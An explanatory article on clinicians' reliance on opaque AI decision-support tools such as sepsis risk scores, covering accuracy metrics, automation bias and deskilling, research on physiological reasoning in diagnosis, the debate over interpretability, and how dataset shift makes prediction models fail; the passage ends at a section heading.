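# Clinicians' reliance on opaque AI outputs and the erosion of physiological reasoning

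## What opaque decision support is, and what reasoning from physiology means

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician a score, an alert, a diagnosis or a recommendation about a patient. Simple forms, such as a warning that two drugs interact, have been in hospitals for decades. Newer products use machine learning, in which a program searches the records of many past patients for combinations of data that went along with an illness, then applies what it found to the current patient. Many of these products are opaque models, or black boxes, meaning that the user cannot see how the patient's data led to the output.

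Doctors learn to reason from physiology. They explain a patient's findings by the bodily mechanisms that cause them, and they predict from those mechanisms what a treatment will do. One worry about opaque models is that clinicians who receive answers all day without any account of the illness may stop working one out themselves. A more immediate worry is that some of the answers are wrong and clinicians have little to check them against.

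### The tools and how many clinicians use them

Risk scores computed from health records are the most widespread kind of opaque decision support in US hospitals. The best-known example estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Epic sells this model as part of the health record software that many hospitals use. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, call it perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care. At their hospitals, it scored every adult patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, using age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' assessments and drugs received.

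A second group of tools reads images and waveforms, such as X-rays, tissue slides, heart tracings and recordings of brain activity. *From promise to practice* (Shahrizaila and Brinkmann, 2026) includes among its examples autoSCORE, a neural network trained on more than 30,000 expert-labelled brain recordings. It classifies a new recording as normal or abnormal and then names the type of abnormality. The newest tools are large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They take a description of a case and write possible diagnoses or a treatment plan, and they can sound fluent and confident even when the content is false.

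The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed US doctors in January and February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). Of the 1,342 who answered the question on use, 72% had brought at least one AI application into their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, gives the share who use AI as 81%, but that figure includes another 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.

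Neither number measures exposure to opaque diagnostic advice. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care (39%), followed by various kinds of paperwork. Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. But doctors reported their own use, and some may not have thought they had "incorporated" a sepsis score that runs in the background of the record system. The share who see such outputs is therefore probably higher than 17%, but the survey does not show by how much.

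### Complexity and secrecy

A model can be a black box because its function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret, a distinction Rudin (2018) draws in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Publishing a model solves only the problem of secrecy. Epic's first sepsis model was a regression, in essence a weighted sum of the inputs, and anyone with the list of weights could follow it. The second version adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Epic gives the full details of this version's development only to customers, but even with those details, nobody can follow the calculation by eye.

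Some products are opaque in both ways. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models in Emergency Intensive Care Unit* reports that Mindray, a maker of medical equipment, sells a language model for intensive care and withholds details of its design and training data for commercial reasons. Even if Mindray published these details, a doctor could not trace why the model had ranked pneumonia above a blood clot for a particular patient. The problem for doctors at the bedside is this inability to say why a given input produced a given output, which *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* calls inference opacity. The paper distinguishes it from training opacity, the inability to say how the training data produced the model's settings.

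US law reflects a similar point. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which decision support software is not a device. One of its four conditions is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the recommendation itself. Opaque tools are therefore legal but not exempt from device regulation. Software that analyses medical images or waveforms is always a device, however well it shows its workings.

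Even a readable model may not describe physiology. Rudin notes that explaining how a model works is different from explaining how the world works. *Stop comparing spells* (Mangalam and Kiyono, 2026) similarly separates interpretability, which is whether a person can read the mathematics, from mechanistic validity, which is whether the mathematics tracks a real bodily process. A three-line regression, for example, may rely on a quirk of how one hospital codes its bills. Clinicians can also use a readable formula without ever reading it. Electrocardiogram machines print a measure of the heart's electrical recovery time, corrected for heart rate. One common formula divides the measured interval by the square root of the time between beats, and it overcorrects when the heart beats fast. Mangalam and Kiyono observe that a clinician may not know which formula the machine uses, let alone where it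 fails.

### One patient with low blood pressure

Suppose a woman of 70, two days after bowel surgery, has a blood pressure of 82/48. Averaged over the heartbeat, that is about 60 millimetres of mercury, where 90 would be ordinary. To a good approximation,

$$\text{mean pressure} = \text{blood pumped per minute} \times \text{resistance of the vessels}.$$

In round numbers, a healthy adult might pump 5 litres a minute against a resistance of 18 units, which gives a pressure of 90. Her pressure of 60 could come from a flow of 3.3 litres against the same resistance. It could equally come from a flow of 7.5 litres through vessels so relaxed that the resistance has dropped to 8. The cuff reading is the same in both cases, so the clinician needs other evidence to tell them apart.

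Perhaps too little blood is returning to her heart, because she is bleeding into the abdomen. Then her skin is likely to be cool and her neck veins flat, and an ultrasound will show a small, underfilled heart beating hard. She needs fluid or blood, and a surgeon. Perhaps the heart itself is pumping weakly after a heart attack. Now the neck veins are full and the lungs may be wet. A drug that strengthens the heartbeat may help, while a litre of fluid could make her breathing much worse. Or the join in her bowel has leaked, infection has spread, and her vessels have opened too wide. Her skin may well be warm. The treatment is antibiotics, control of the leak, usually some fluid, and a drug such as norepinephrine that tightens the vessels. (There is a further possibility, an obstruction such as a clot in the lungs or fluid squeezing the heart, which calls for removing the obstruction.)

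In *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care*, Réa-Neto and Vieira (2026) use shock, the state of dangerously poor circulation, to argue that the predominant mechanism determines which treatment comes first. In one error they describe, a team gives norepinephrine to a patient with low blood pressure, attributes the problem to widened vessels, and overlooks hidden blood loss or a failing heart. The team can catch this error by checking what the mechanism predicts. If widened vessels were the whole explanation, tightening them with norepinephrine should restore the circulation as well as the pressure. If the patient's hands stay cold and urine output stops, the team needs to revise its explanation. Réa-Neto and Vieira concede that a plausible mechanism does not confirm a diagnosis, and that nobody has formally evaluated how much this kind of coherence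 test adds.

The same clinician might instead see a display that reads "high risk". Mangalam and Kiyono imagine one that gives a patient who looks well a 73% probability of sepsis within six hours. The number may reflect a subtle drift in the patient's vital signs, or a medication list that happens to resemble those of past septic patients. The clinician cannot tell which, and so cannot tell whether the examination findings count against the score or were already included in it. The difficulty is worse with the woman after surgery, because bleeding, a heart attack and a leaking bowel could all raise a risk score but need different treatments.

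The score is still useful because it can prompt a nurse looking after several patients to see one of them sooner, and it doesn't have to explain the illness to do that. It becomes a problem when clinicians use it in place of the examination it should prompt.

### What the accuracy figures mean

Dutta and colleagues ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 198,494 hospital visits without showing clinicians the scores. Sepsis occurred in 2.9% of the visits, by the definition used to train the model. At the alert threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, their results work out as follows for every 1,000 visits.

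| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above threshold | 24 | 187 | 211 |
| Score below threshold | 5 | 784 | 789 |
| Total | 29 | 971 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the model flags, here 24 of 29, or 83%. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom the model does not flag, here 784 of 971, or 81%. A doctor looking at an alert wants to know how many flagged patients have sepsis. That share, the positive predictive value, is only 24 of 211, or 11%. Most alerts are false because the 971 patients without sepsis far outnumber the 29 with it. If sepsis were present in 10% of visits, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the positive predictive value would rise to about 32%.

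Developers most often quote the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dutta and colleagues found 0.89, but the value depends heavily on which patients are compared. About two thirds of the visits were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and a septic patient is easy to rank above someone with a sprained ankle. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. A model with a high AUROC can also still produce many false alarms. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found values from 0.82 to 0.92 in four US health systems, together with low positive predictive value and a heavy burden of alerts.

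A model is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 20% risk, about 20% turn out to have the condition. Halving every predicted risk would make a well-calibrated model badly calibrated but leave its AUROC unchanged, because the patients would still be ranked in the same order. Epic's score is easy to misread as a percentage because it runs from 0 to 100, but a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. The threshold used for the table above was 9.

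### Following the output, and losing the skill

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output over other evidence. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) divides the resulting errors into commission and omission. In an error of commission, wrong advice displaces a correct judgement. For example, a sepsis alert fires for the woman after surgery, and a doctor who had suspected a heart attack orders a large volume of fluid instead. In an error of omission, no alert appears and the clinician misses the problem. Errors of omission may be harder to guard against because the absence of an alert is nearly always correct. In the table, only 5 of 789 unflagged visits involved sepsis. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, warns that people watch a system less carefully when it rarely fails.

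Clinicians often rely on an AI output only in part. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) points out that they may follow one piece of a recommendation and ignore the rest, and that wrong advice sometimes prompts a test that turns out to help. Counting accepted and rejected outputs does not capture either of these.

Automation bias concerns a single decision. Deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling, which all appear in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025), concern what happens to a clinician over months and years. Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. Never-skilling is a trainee's failure to acquire the ability because AI did the task from the start. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (Vaishya and Vaish, 2026) describes a resident who becomes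 good at checking an answer without learning how to produce one. Mis-skilling is learning the AI's errors as truth. If a program repeatedly marks a harmless muscle artefact on a brain recording as a seizure, a trainee who studies its output may come to see seizures there too, and will keep seeing them after the software is no longer used.

### Three claims that need different evidence

People who worry about opaque decision support tend to treat several claims as one, though each can be true or false independently. A tired doctor may follow bad advice without having lost any skill, and a model may become much less accurate in a hospital where everyone ignores it.

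One claim is that clinicians defer to wrong outputs. To test it, researchers have to know which outputs are wrong and how comparable clinicians judge the same cases without advice, because doctors also make mistakes unaided. Researchers can't test the claim using only records that show clinicians usually agree with a tool, since both may be right.

Clinicians may also lose the ability to reason without the tool, or never gain it. Testing this requires measuring their performance with the software switched off, ideally before and after a long period of use and against a group that never had it. The test also has to involve physiological reasoning, because a decline in spotting growths on a screen would not show that anyone had become worse at working out why a blood pressure is low. In the AMA survey, 70% of doctors were somewhat or very concerned about skill loss among students and residents,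 compared with 28% about their own. These figures are opinions about the risk, not measurements of skill loss.

The remaining claim is that models go wrong after installation, without anybody noticing, as patients, equipment or medical practice come to differ from the training data. Only follow-up that compares outputs with what later happened to patients can show that a model has gone wrong, and showing that nobody noticed requires separate evidence about what the hospital was checking. Measured accuracy also depends on how the outcome is defined. Dutta and colleagues scored one set of predictions against three accepted definitions of sepsis and got an AUROC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition. A hospital that changed its definition could therefore see its model's measured accuracy rise or fall even if the model and the patients stayed the same.

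## Does knowing the mechanism make diagnosis better?

Losing the habit of reasoning from physiology matters only if the habit helps patients. Medical schools have long assumed that it does, and for about a century nearly everyone in medical education has agreed that students need at least two years of basic science. In *The Value of Basic Science in Clinical Diagnosis*, Woods, Neville and colleagues (2006) had trouble finding the basis for this agreement. Kidney specialists and anaesthetists plainly use physiology every day, but doctors rarely mention it when researchers ask them to think aloud about routine cases.

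### Teaching the same diseases in two ways

Between 2005 and 2007, a group of Canadian researchers tested whether knowing a disease's mechanism makes people better at diagnosing it. They taught beginners a few diseases, explained the mechanisms to only some of them, and then gave everyone new written cases to diagnose.

Woods, Brooks and Norman (2005), in *The value of basic science in clinical diagnosis*, taught 36 undergraduates about four kinds of nerve and muscle disorder, distinguished by where the damage lies: in the nerve cells that carry commands down from the brain, in those that carry them on to the muscle, at the junction between nerve and muscle, or in the muscle itself. One group learned how damage at each site produces its symptoms. The other learned how probable each symptom is in each disorder. Both groups did equally well straight after the lesson. A week later, the mechanism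 group still got 52% of the cases right, while the probability group had dropped to 43%. Guessing among the four disorders would give 25%.

The participants were psychology students who barely knew the medical vocabulary, and probabilities are hard for anyone to memorise, so the comparison may have exaggerated the benefit of learning the mechanism. Woods and colleagues raised both problems themselves and ran a better experiment in 2006, with 58 medical students and real diseases such as stroke, lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. Each student spent 15 to 20 minutes reading about four diseases. Both groups read the same lists of symptoms, but 32 students also read how each disease produced its symptoms, while the other 26 read facts such as prevalence and prognosis instead. Both groups diagnosed about 70% of cases correctly at first. After a week, the figures were 62% with mechanism and 51% without,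 a difference of one or two diagnoses on a test of twelve cases.

The mechanism group did not remember the symptoms any better. On a direct memory test a week later, the two groups scored 6.1 and 6.0 out of 8. Woods and colleagues suggest that a causal account helps students see which findings in a case belong together, so that they give those findings more weight, but the researchers concede that this process is not well understood. Neither group spent its study time practising on cases, so the experiment leaves open whether practice would have helped more than learning the mechanism, which matters for curriculum planning.

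Woods, Brooks and Norman (2007), in *It all make sense*, taught students invented diseases, which none of them could have met before. A week after training, students who had learned why each feature occurs diagnosed 89% of cases correctly, compared with 78% for those who had learned only the features. In a second experiment, students relied more on the causal information after a delay, which fits the idea that people use a mechanism to rebuild what they have forgotten.

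A memorised list should work best on textbook cases. *The role of biomedical knowledge in diagnosis of difficult clinical cases* (Woods, Brooks and Norman, 2007) examined harder ones, adding irrelevant findings to some test cases and describing others in unfamiliar terms. Students who knew the mechanisms did better on both kinds. In a second experiment, which tested students a week after training, the reported advantage was only for unfamiliar terms. Knowing the mechanism could help there because someone who has memorised "muscle weakness" from a list may not recognise it in a patient who can no longer lift a kettle, but someone who knows that the disease stops muscles from contracting can connect the two.

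In *Speed kills?*, another study in the series, Woods, Howey and colleagues (2006) taught psychology students four invented hormone diseases, with or without the causes, and told them either to diagnose as fast as possible or to take their time. Students who knew the causes did better than the others when hurried (71% correct against 66%) but worse when told to be thorough (67% against 73%). The researchers had predicted this pattern and took it as a sign of expert-like understanding, which works quickly. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that a doctor with a risk score on the screen would benefit from stopping to reason the case through, because taking time did not help the students who knew the causes. Gaps of five or six points among beginners are too small to settle the question.

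These findings are little evidence about experts. Many of the participants knew a disease only from one short lesson, whereas an experienced doctor may remember dozens of patients with it and often diagnoses by resemblance to them. Invented diseases widen the gap because nobody has experience of them. Their mechanisms are also true by construction, while the mechanisms taught in real medicine may be incomplete or wrong. The students also worked from tidy written summaries and never had to examine anybody or predict a treatment's effects.

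### What experienced doctors do with physiology

Experienced doctors who rarely mention physiology may still be able to use it, according to the theory of encapsulation. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* (Schmidt and Mamede, 2020) describes the theory in stages. Junior students build long causal chains, such as one leading from a contaminated syringe to the symptoms of an infected heart valve. As they apply this knowledge to more cases, they condense the chain into a single concept, such as "sepsis". Later they arrange such concepts into "illness scripts", which are mental outlines of who tends to get a disease, what goes wrong in the body and what the doctor will see. On this theory, an expert who says "sepsis" still knows the steps behind it and can reason through them when a patient doesn't fit the script.

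Some evidence for unpacking comes from a study, cited by Woods and colleagues, in which experts made extensive use of basic science on very difficult problems. Other research has found that doctors recognise encapsulated concepts faster and more accurately than students do. This is weaker support than it looks because experts also recognise ordinary clinical terms better, so the concepts may accompany expertise without contributing to it.

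The psychologist Vimla Patel reached a nearly opposite view. In a 1988 study, Patel's group had medical students read basic science texts and then diagnose and explain a case of an infected heart valve. The students applied the science inconsistently or incorrectly. McLaughlin, Novak and colleagues (2010) recount in *Does Applying Biomedical Knowledge Improve Diagnostic Performance When Solving Electrolyte Problems?* that Patel's group concluded that people diagnose with clinical knowledge and use physiology to explain the answer, which makes physiology redundant for the diagnosis itself. Patel, Groen and Norman expressed this as the hypothesis that basic science and clinical knowledge are two different worlds. (Norman also co-authored the learning experiments above.) They found that students from a problem-based curriculum, who explained cases in great biological detail, were more prone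 to errors of scientific fact and to circular explanations. Patel later allowed that physiology may help doctors make sense of the findings when a case is uncertain.

McLaughlin and colleagues compared 13 first-year medical students with 19 nephrologists (kidney specialists) in a field where physiology ought to matter. Both groups thought aloud while working through four real cases of disturbed blood salts and acidity. One patient was a 62-year-old woman with several days of diarrhoea and high blood potassium. A nephrologist reached the correct diagnosis by reasoning that her kidneys were getting rid of potassium as they should, so the excess had probably come out of her cells. Her blood was too acidic, and when cells take up hydrogen ions to buffer the acid, potassium moves out.

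Students and nephrologists both mentioned an average of 1.8 key physiological concepts per case, but the nephrologists were right 87% of the time and the students 64%. Among students, using these concepts was associated with much higher odds of a correct answer (an odds ratio of 4.66, where 1 means no association). Among nephrologists, the ratio was 1.72, and the margin of error included 1. This result fits both Patel's view and encapsulation, because thinking aloud captures only what people put into words. The study was also observational, so it cannot show that using the concepts caused the students' success.

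*The Role of Biomedical Knowledge in Clinical Reasoning* (Monajemi, 2014) attributes part of the dispute between Patel's side and the encapsulation theorists to different definitions of "biomedical knowledge". Patel's side means the science of the normal body, while the encapsulation theorists mean the science of what goes wrong in disease. Both sides accept that experts seldom explain mechanisms explicitly in routine work. They disagree about whether experts would diagnose worse if they had never learned any mechanisms, and no experiment can test this by removing that knowledge from an expert.

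According to the theory of encapsulation, doctors form these compressed concepts by applying mechanisms to one patient after another. A trainee whose AI software supplies the word "sepsis" might learn the word without the causal chain behind it, and so have no mechanism to reason from when a patient doesn't fit the usual pattern. This is an inference from the theory, and the experiments above did not test it.

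### A plausible mechanism that led to deaths

Experts who reason carefully from physiology can still be badly wrong. Heart attack survivors who have extra heartbeats from the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, are more likely to die suddenly. It was reasonable to think that the extra beats could set off a fatal rhythm and that drugs which suppressed them would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. Its design favoured the theory, because the investigators first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients and randomised only the 1,727 whose extra beats had responded.

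Two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, increased deaths. The *Preliminary report* (1989) counted 56 deaths among 730 patients taking them (7.7%) and 22 among 725 on placebo (3.0%). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count, over an average of ten months, as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or roughly one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were meant to prevent, caused 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo. The final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), lists the mechanism of the excess deaths as unknown.

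A cardiologist who checked the theory at the bedside would have found it confirmed, because the extra beats did go away. Researchers could find the mistake only by counting deaths and using a comparison group. The kind of check described for the woman with low blood pressure after surgery therefore offers limited reassurance. If her doctors have the wrong explanation, they may learn this from her response to treatment within hours. But no single doctor could have detected one extra death per 21 patients over ten months, in a group where some would have died anyway.

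### The argument for accuracy over explanation

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that a medical AI system's accuracy matters more than whether anyone can explain its output. Episodes like CAST support his position.

1. In a field such as structural engineering, experts know the relevant causes well enough to explain their decisions and predict the results. It makes sense to demand explanations from them.
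2. Medicine is often not like that. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and how lithium steadies mood remains uncertain.
3. Where knowledge of causes is this patchy, careful testing is a better guide than theory. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they thought that removing more tissue would make recurrence less likely, and trials eventually proved them wrong.
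4. Doctors' own judgement is often opaque as well. They adjust for a patient's age or other illnesses through associations that they could not fully spell out.
5. A less accurate tool misses more disease or sends more healthy people for needless tests.

London concludes that a blanket preference for simpler models, without good reason to expect some other benefit to patients, is "simply a lethal prejudice". People may also mistake the associations they can see in a readable model for causes they can act on. Doctors made much the same mistake with the drugs tested in CAST, because extra heartbeats predicted death but suppressing them did not prevent it.

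The strongest part of London's argument is the claim that testing is more reliable than theory, but the examples are treatments that doctors gave to thousands of people, where a trial can show whether the treatment works. No trial can establish why one woman's blood pressure is 82/48 tonight. London could answer that a model with a good record on thousands of similar patients is still more likely to be right than her doctor's theory. Often it would be, but the doctor would still need a way to tell when she differs from those patients.

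In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard accept that examples such as aspirin count against an outright ban on opaque tools, but they deny that the more accurate tool is always better for patients. A model can help only through what clinicians do with it, and people who find a system opaque may reject its advice even after watching it perform well. In that case, a less accurate model that clinicians understand could do more good. Some clinicians also don't need high accuracy. In one study they cite, some users wanted a program only to point out suspicious areas of an image for a pathologist to judge. Hatherley and colleagues add that it may be unnecessary to choose between accuracy and interpretability, since Rudin argues that readable models can often match opaque ones on data such as health records.

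The two sides are closer than the talk of "lethal prejudice" suggests. London also wants trials that compare AI systems with ordinary care and measure patient outcomes. They still dispute whether clinicians make better decisions when they can see how a model works, which is partly a question for experiment. Hatherley and colleagues expect little from explanations that designers add to an opaque model afterwards. If a program highlights part of a breast scan and the doctor disagrees with its verdict, the highlighting gives the doctor little reason to change their mind.

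### Can a black box be reliable enough to believe?

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend opaque models with a theory of justified belief they call computational reliabilism. On this theory, a doctor may believe an output without knowing how the model produced it, if the process gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence of reliability can come from tests against known answers and real data, checks that the results do not depend on some quirk of the model, the record of earlier use, and expert judgement. They also doubt that a second program that explains the model would settle whether to trust it, because someone would then have to show that the second program deserved trust.

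They do not think a justified belief is enough to act on. Suppose a reliable model predicts a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, to be safe. Another waits for symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Knowing that the model is reliable is not enough to decide between these choices.

A model that is right "most of the time" can still be more reliable for some outputs than for others. Epic's sepsis model is nearly always correct when it gives no alert, but most of its alerts are false, so a doctor could reasonably trust the absence of an alert and still doubt an alert.

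Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, reply that a reliable model can become unreliable. They imagine a cancer-grading model that has learned to treat doubtful scans as serious when the patient lives near a toxic factory. At first this is correct. Then the factory closes and the local risk disappears, but five years later the model's grades are leading to unnecessary surgery. The error is hard to spot because a patient who has lost a harmless tumour looks the same as one whose life the surgeon saved. Véliz and colleagues say that only randomised trials could reveal the overtreatment. That may be too strong, since pathologists who examine the removed tumours might notice that they are milder than before. But the model's original test results would not reveal the problem.

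The same example weakens the comparison with aspirin. Aspirin acts on the body the same way from year to year, as Véliz and colleagues observe, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. Even a model that stays the same can become wrong when the patients it is used on change. Véliz and colleagues also distinguish the trust a model deserves from the trust people give it. Showing that doctors are justified in trusting a reliable model does not prevent them from trusting it too much.

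Durán and Jongsma acknowledge that a health system that hands decisions to algorithms may leave its staff without proper training, but they put this problem outside the scope of their paper. It still matters to their theory, because expert judgement is one of their grounds for calling a model reliable. If experts start getting their view of a case from the model, their agreement with it is no longer evidence that it is right.

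### What would be lost if physiological reasoning declined

The best evidence is for a loss of retention, which would mainly affect learners. A student who never learned the mechanisms would probably forget sooner which findings point to which disease. Clinicians need that knowledge even if software is always available, because they have to decide what to ask, examine and measure before the software has much to work on.

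Diagnosis of unusual cases would also get worse. Schmidt and Mamede summarise a series of studies in which students practised diagnosing cases, and some of the students explained aloud how each finding came about. A week later, the students who had explained were better at diagnosing similar cases, but only when the cases were less familiar and required a lot of physiology. A hospital that tracked only its doctors' performance on common illnesses might therefore miss a decline in how well they diagnose unusual ones.

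Physiological reasoning also gives a clinician a way to check an output against something other than the model. Maung (2016), in *The causal explanatory functions of medical diagnoses*, describes a patient with right-sided paralysis from cerebral palsy who then receives a diagnosis of stroke in the left half of the brain. Such strokes often paralyse the right side, so the diagnosis and the paralysis are statistically associated, but the stroke does not explain this patient's paralysis, which was there already. Some models do learn relations that contradict physiology, and a model that had learned only this association could count the old paralysis as evidence of a new stroke. A doctor who asks what caused the paralysis might notice this mistake.

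A doctor's separate judgment can be a useful check on a model even if the doctor is less accurate. Suppose that, on some yes-or-no question, a model is wrong about 10 patients in 100 and a doctor who works separately is wrong about 20. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about only 2. They will disagree about 26, and the model will be right about 18 of those. The doctor should therefore not overrule the model just because they disagree, but each disagreement is a reason to examine the patient again or order another test, and the 26 disagreements include 8 of the model's 10 errors. If the doctor just accepts the model's output, all 10 errors go through. In practice, the benefit would usually be smaller because doctor and model often work from the same records, so their errors are seldom unrelated. The benefit also depends on the doctor forming a view of the case before seeing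 the output, or at least without relying on it.

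## What prediction models learn, and why it fails when conditions change

How a model learns to predict partly determines whether it tends to make the same mistakes as a doctor. During training, a program adjusts the model's settings until its predictions fit the outcomes of past patients as closely as possible. The model can use any feature that improves the fit, whether it reflects the disease, the habits of the staff or the make of the scanner. The model works as long as the associations it learned hold in new patients.

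### Two things that can change

Let $x$ stand for everything the model receives about a patient, and let $y$ be 1 if the patient has the outcome and 0 if not. The training data follow some joint distribution $P(x, y)$, which gives the frequency of every combination of findings and outcome. Probability theory allows us to split it into two factors:

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x).$$

The first factor, $P(x)$, is the mix of patients. The second, $P(y \mid x)$, is the risk that goes with a given set of findings, and this is what a risk model tries to estimate. If the model predicts $f(x)$, its average error in use is

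$$\sum_x P(x)\,e(x), \qquad e(x) = \sum_y P(y \mid x)\,L(f(x), y),$$

where $L$ is the penalty for predicting $f(x)$ when the outcome turns out to be $y$.

In covariate shift, the mix of patients, $P(x)$, changes, but the risk for each kind of patient, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. The model's error for each kind, $e(x)$, also stays the same, but its average error can change because some kinds of patients become more common. A model that estimated every risk exactly would stay accurate, but real models are approximate and tend to be worst for patients who were rare in the training data. Suppose a model's predictions are off by 2 percentage points for patients under 80 and by 10 points for those 80 or older. If the share of older patients rises from 5% to 30%, the average error rises from 2.4 points to 4.4.

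In concept drift, $P(y \mid x)$ changes, so the same findings carry a different risk. A new drug might halve the death rate from an infection, while a model trained before the drug existed would keep predicting the old rate. Even a model that was perfect before the change becomes wrong, and no amount of older data can fix it. Concept drift is also harder to notice than a change in $P(x)$, which a hospital can see from the inputs as they arrive. To see a change in $P(y \mid x)$, the hospital has to wait for outcomes.

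Not everyone uses the terms this way. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* (Al-Horani and Tadesse, 2026) also defines concept drift as a change in the relation between predictors and outcomes. But *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for the effect of changing inputs on a model's performance, which would include the example of the older patients. This looser usage can mislead, because a fall in performance does not show what changed, and the remedy depends on the cause.

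Some changes affect both factors. Al-Horani and Tadesse list new laboratory instruments as a cause of shifting inputs, but a new instrument can also change the risk attached to each value. Suppose a new machine gives creatinine readings 10% higher than the old one did. Creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys clear, so a patient with a given reading now has slightly better kidney function than a patient with the same reading had last year.

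### When the disease becomes rarer

The same joint distribution also splits the other way:

$$P(x, y) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y).$$

Here $P(y)$ is the prevalence, and $P(x \mid y)$ describes what patients with and without the disease look like. In the simplest kind of prevalence shift, $P(y)$ changes while $P(x \mid y)$ stays the same. For example, fewer people may have the disease, but patients with and without it look the same as before. Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC don't change, because they depend only on $P(x \mid y)$, but the positive predictive value changes because it also depends on $P(y)$.

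Take a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and move it from a ward where 10% of patients have the disease to one where 2% do. For every 1,000 patients:

| | 10% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 80 | 16 |
| False alerts | 90 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 80 of 170, or 47% | 16 of 114, or 14% |

About half of the alerts on the first ward are correct, compared with one in seven on the second. A report that gives only the AUROC would not show this difference.

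The predicted risks go wrong as well. Bayes' theorem, written in odds, gives

$$\frac{P(y=1 \mid x)}{P(y=0 \mid x)} = \frac{P(y=1)}{P(y=0)} \times \frac{P(x \mid y=1)}{P(x \mid y=0)}.$$

The last fraction has not changed, but the one before it has fallen from 1/9 to 1/49, so every patient's odds have shrunk by a factor of about 5.4. A patient whose findings meant a 50% risk on the first ward has a risk of about 16% on the second. Strictly, this kind of prevalence shift is also a form of concept drift, since $P(y \mid x)$ has changed. It is easy to correct by dividing everyone's odds by 5.4.

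Dividing the odds in this way can make predictions too low if the disease has become rarer because patients are younger. If the model already takes age into account, its predictions will already have fallen. A hospital can't tell from the disease rate alone whether the correction is needed. It helps to know whether the disease causes the predictors or the predictors cause the disease. Influenza causes fever and cough in much the same way at the end of an epidemic as at its height, so the correction is reasonable when a model predicts influenza from those symptoms. Age contributes to heart attacks, so a change in patients' ages should not change the risk at each age, and a model that includes age should not need the correction. In practice, both kinds of change often occur together, because a clinic with less disease may also see it earlier and in milder forms, which lowers sensitivity too.

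### The pneumonia model and asthma

In 2015, the computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues described a problem from a 1990s project to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate model. But another program, trained on the same data, produced rules that people could read, and one of them was that asthma lowers the risk of death.

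The rule was true of the data because patients who had asthma as well as pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where they did so well that they died less often than other patients. The neural network had probably learned the same association, and the researchers decided against using it because nobody could see what other associations like this it had learned.

To see what went wrong, write the risk as an average over the treatments $a$ that patients receive:

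$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_a P(a \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, a).$$

The first term under the sum is hospital policy, and the second is what happens to such patients under a given treatment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of asthmatic patients go to intensive care, where 5% die, and that 25% of the rest die. Their overall death rate is 6%. If other patients with pneumonia die at a rate of 10%, a model that ranks the asthmatic patients as safer is correct. But if the hospital then uses the model to decide whom to send home, the asthmatic patients lose intensive care, and their death rate rises towards 25%. Using the model this way causes the concept drift. Testing on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the danger, because the asthmatic patients among them had also received intensive care.

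Removing asthma from the inputs might not fix the problem, because the model could get the same information from an inhaler prescription. Caruana's group instead built a readable model that was nearly as accurate as the best opaque ones. It showed each input's contribution separately, so a doctor could find the asthma term and correct it.

Anyone who knows physiology can spot this fault at once if they can see the rule. Asthma narrows the airways and pneumonia fills the air sacs, and no known mechanism would make the first protect against the second. A doctor who saw only the output "low risk" for one asthmatic patient would have much less reason to suspect a fault, because many patients with mild pneumonia are at low risk.

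### The hour of a blood test and the origin of an X-ray

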